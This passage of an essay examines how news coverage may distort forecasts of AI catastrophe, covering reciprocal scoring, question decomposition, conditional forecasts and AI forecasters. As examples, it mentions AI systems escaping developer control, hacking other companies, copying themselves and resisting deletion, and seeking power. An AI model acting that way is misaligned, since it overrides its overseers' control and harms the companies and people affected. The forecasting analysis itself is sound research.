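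Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for the best Brier scores for accuracy, and another competed to match a panel of superforecasters. A third was told that accuracy would not affect its pay. The median participants in the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the median participant in the third. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the group that predicted superforecasters did slightly worse than the Brier group.

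Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms, calls these results very promising but points out that the two groups did not predict each other. The superforecasters were trying to predict real outcomes, which tied the target to the truth, and a panel's answer about extinction would have no such tie. Lehmann considers the evidence for this family of methods "sparse and weak".

News about AI risk can distort forecasts by changing what forecasters expect each other to say. Suppose everyone on both teams privately believes the probability is 5%, but expects the other team to say 12% after a month of alarming headlines. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from the others. With equal weights, everyone reports 8.5%. The two teams' medians match, so everyone gets a perfect score even though nobody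 believes the probability is 8.5%.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records wouldn't expect one another to be biased. But they earned those records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, when outcomes could show them their errors. Another problem is that information only one person has is useless for predicting others' forecasts. Karger and colleagues would solve this with large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9^50). That helps with obscure evidence, but a famous estimate such as Hinton's 10% to 20% is still the easiest for forecasters to expect others to know.

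The persuasion tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who did this best put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who did it worst put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone who answers 32% in a group that typically answers far lower will predict the group badly even if their arguments are good. Giving extra weight to good predictors could therefore favor conventional opinions.

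In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring. That seems right, since reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to put in effort but can't detect an error shared by a whole profession.

### First estimates and separate steps

A simpler precaution is to collect everyone's estimate before they discuss the question. In the Delphi method, experts rate risks anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of AI risks that used this method over three rounds in late 2025. Anonymity limits the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, and the first round shows what people thought before they influenced one another.

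Averaging forecasts does not remove the influence of news that all the forecasters have read. Suppose 100 forecasters each make errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the average will typically be off by 1 point. If a quarter of the variance comes from coverage that everyone saw, the average will typically be off by about 5 points, and adding another thousand forecasters would hardly reduce that error.

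Breaking a catastrophe into steps limits how far one story can move an estimate. For example, a forecaster might give these probabilities:

- Someone builds an AI able to overpower humanity this century: 60%
- People lose control of it, if someone builds it: 15%
- They never regain control, if they lose it: 40%

A forecaster might estimate a 3.6% probability of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, with the middle step at 15%. A report that a model has escaped from a test is mainly evidence about that middle step. If the forecaster then raises the total to 20% and leaves the other steps unchanged, the middle step must have risen to 83%. A forecaster unwilling to defend 83% has to lower the total or say what else changed.

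A forum post called *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes decomposition as borrowing another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. This makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but both of their estimates omit whatever the model leaves out, such as a catastrophe in which terrorists use AI that remains under human control. Errors in the steps also multiply, so if each of three probabilities is a fifth too low, their product is about half what it should be.

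### Questions that resolve sooner

Researchers can also look for earlier events that would indicate whether a catastrophe is coming. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to develop clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which future is likely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried this for AI.

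The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then for events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases conditional on an earlier event. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

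The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much the forecaster expects to learn from it. A question about an event that would transform someone's opinion has a low value if the event will almost certainly never happen. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison had a higher value than all ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

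The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best website question. These forecasters therefore thought that even a deadly AI disaster would leave most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved, so a week of headlines about something smaller should reduce it very little.

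Precise criteria also keep a dramatic story from getting too much weight. One question the experts rated highly would resolve positively if, by 2050, developers had to try to disable or destroy a costly AI because it had sought power, for instance by hacking. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026, but that alone wouldn't meet the criterion.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The sample of eight forecasters was very small, and they had to judge remote possibilities quickly. The experts were all highly concerned and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion. Its measure also depends on people knowing how they would react to an event, which the researchers suggest checking when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus has hosted the extinction question and four of the most informative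 indicators since August 2024, so anyone can record a conditional forecast.

### Forecasting one's own reaction

Forecasters can test directly for overreaction by recording in advance how an event would change their estimate, then comparing that with their estimate after the event. Suppose a panel puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%. It also gives a 30% chance that within a year an AI will escape its developer's control and break into another company. The panel says that if this happens, its estimate of catastrophe will be 8%.

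These numbers determine the estimate if the incident does *not* happen, because the two conditional estimates must average 5%:

0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × x = 5%, so x = 3.7%

Other things being equal, the panel's estimate should therefore fall to 3.7% if the year passes without an incident and rise to 8% if one happens. If the panel instead raises its estimate to 20%, it has moved 12 points further than it said it should and needs a reason for the difference.

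A rise from 5% to 8% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.65, and a rise to 20% implies one of 4.75. But 20% is inconsistent with the panel's earlier estimates of a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance of such an incident. Those estimates allow at most 5/30, or 16.7%, after an incident, even if every path to catastrophe began with one. Either the earlier estimates were wrong or the panel has learned something besides the fact that the incident happened.

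A panel that estimated an 8% probability of AI catastrophe if an incident occurred may be right to raise its estimate to 20% after one does. The 8% was an average over everything that would have counted as an incident, from an embarrassing break-in to a model that copies itself to thousands of computers and resists deletion. If the panel thought one incident in ten would be bad enough to justify 20%, the other nine would justify an average of only 6.7%. Raising the estimate to 20% is legitimate if the real incident was among the worst tenth, if other evidence arrived in the meantime, such as a government refusing to investigate, or if the incident exposed a mistake in the panel's reasoning. In each case the panel can write down the reason. Widespread media coverage of the incident would not be a legitimate reason.

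We can't tell from this comparison which forecast was wrong. People may think about the conditional question for ten seconds and the real event for a week, so the 20% they gave after the event could be the better estimate. Asking again in a quieter month would help, as it would with the polls. Since panellists may stick to an earlier answer, a fair test would put the conditional question to only a random half of them before the event.

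Conditional forecasts measure how strongly one event is evidence for another, which is what this test needs, but they don't measure the effect of a policy. In an example from Karger and colleagues, governments are more likely to impose a mask mandate in a severe pandemic, so expected deaths can be higher with a mandate even if masks save lives. The estimated probability of catastrophe "if governments halt AI development" could be high for the same reason.

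Some panels have already forecast how much particular advances in AI should change their estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. News that models had gained those abilities should therefore raise the specialists' median estimate fivefold.

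In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Members of the public gave 35%. The experts' median for a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Any such catastrophe would also meet the lower threshold, so learning that an event had met it should raise the 2% to about 2/62, or 3.2%. This is approximate because it divides one median by another. An event in 2027 would justify a larger rise, since the experts gave only a one-in-four chance that the first such event, if one happened at all, would come by 2031.

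### Whether forecasters overreact to AI news

No published study appears to follow forecasts of AI catastrophe through September 2026, so nobody has shown whether forecasters overreacted to Coxon's warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered too early to help. Metaculus would be the natural place to look for a change, but a single reading, such as the 1% above, can't show one.

Longterm Wiki gives Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of "strong" AGI as July 2031 at the start of 2025, and a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives its forecast for AGI as February 2033 on 4 September 2026. If both refer to the same question, the expected date moved later during 20 months of intense coverage. These second-hand figures are a hint at most, because the forecast could have swung back and forth in between, and a date for AGI is not a probability of catastrophe.

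Evidence from other subjects is mixed. The volunteer geopolitical forecasters whom Augenblick and Rabin studied changed their estimates too much, while traders may change theirs too little. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) examined basketball contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange for betting on events, and found that prices may adjust only gradually even to public information about a game in progress. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, but the analysis tested calibration, which can miss overreaction.

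*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Although Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly right, a large jump in estimates after a surprising result may be an overdue correction rather than an overreaction.

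### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that professional forecasters on Metaculus were only slightly ahead, and according to Alexander, AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. AI systems don't get tired or worry about looking foolish, but they learn about current events by reading the news.

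The clearest evidence that the amount of coverage can distort AI forecasts comes from small open models, which are much weaker than the leading ones. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested forecasters built on such models on 500 questions whose answers were known. The average forecast was 20% when the system found no relevant articles and 46% when it found three to five, though only 15% of the events happened. Because events that get more coverage may be more likely, the researchers also tested adding five balanced articles to each question, which raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points. The number of articles alone seems to have raised the estimates, much as double counting would in people. Having the model make a separate forecast from each article and taking the median removed this effect, which improved accuracy.

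Other tests found that models changed their forecasts too little. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired Metaculus questions with news items in 1,613 cases. Small models often moved in the right direction, but by much less than the human forecasters did. The study treats the human crowd's change as correct, so if the crowd overreacts, some of the models' apparent underreaction is good judgement. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models given news sources made more cautious forecasts than the market. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes improved models' forecasts and sometimes made them worse, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which models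 changed their estimates more when they read opposing articles, whereas expert forecasters make small, frequent changes.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks four leading models, which search the web themselves, for the probability of such a catastrophe and reports the median on its dashboard. On 10 September 2026, the median probability that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. In the spring, the expert panel had answered a similar question with 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

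The models' forecasts may have been higher than the experts' because the models made them about two days after Coxon's post, when the web was full of warnings. But the models could also take account of the July incident, which happened after the experts had answered, and their estimates might have been higher even without any news. The dashboard has no earlier forecasts for comparison. It has since run weekly, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so its record should show whether the estimates fall as coverage fades. However, the Institute replaces models as better ones appear, and the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so a replacement could hide a fall or create a false one. Keeping the original four running alongside their successors would solve that.

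The dashboard also includes conditional forecasts. If AI capabilities in March 2027 are at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, the models' estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Anyone can compare the real change with that figure in the spring. But models may be bad at conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and that experts still thought the systems were behind the best superforecasters.

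Researchers could run an experiment on AI forecasters that is impossible with people, because a model can start afresh each time. They could give a model a file of evidence about the July incident and ask for its p(doom), then give a fresh copy the same file plus 50 articles repeating the same evidence. Any consistent difference between the two answers would be distortion caused by the repetition.
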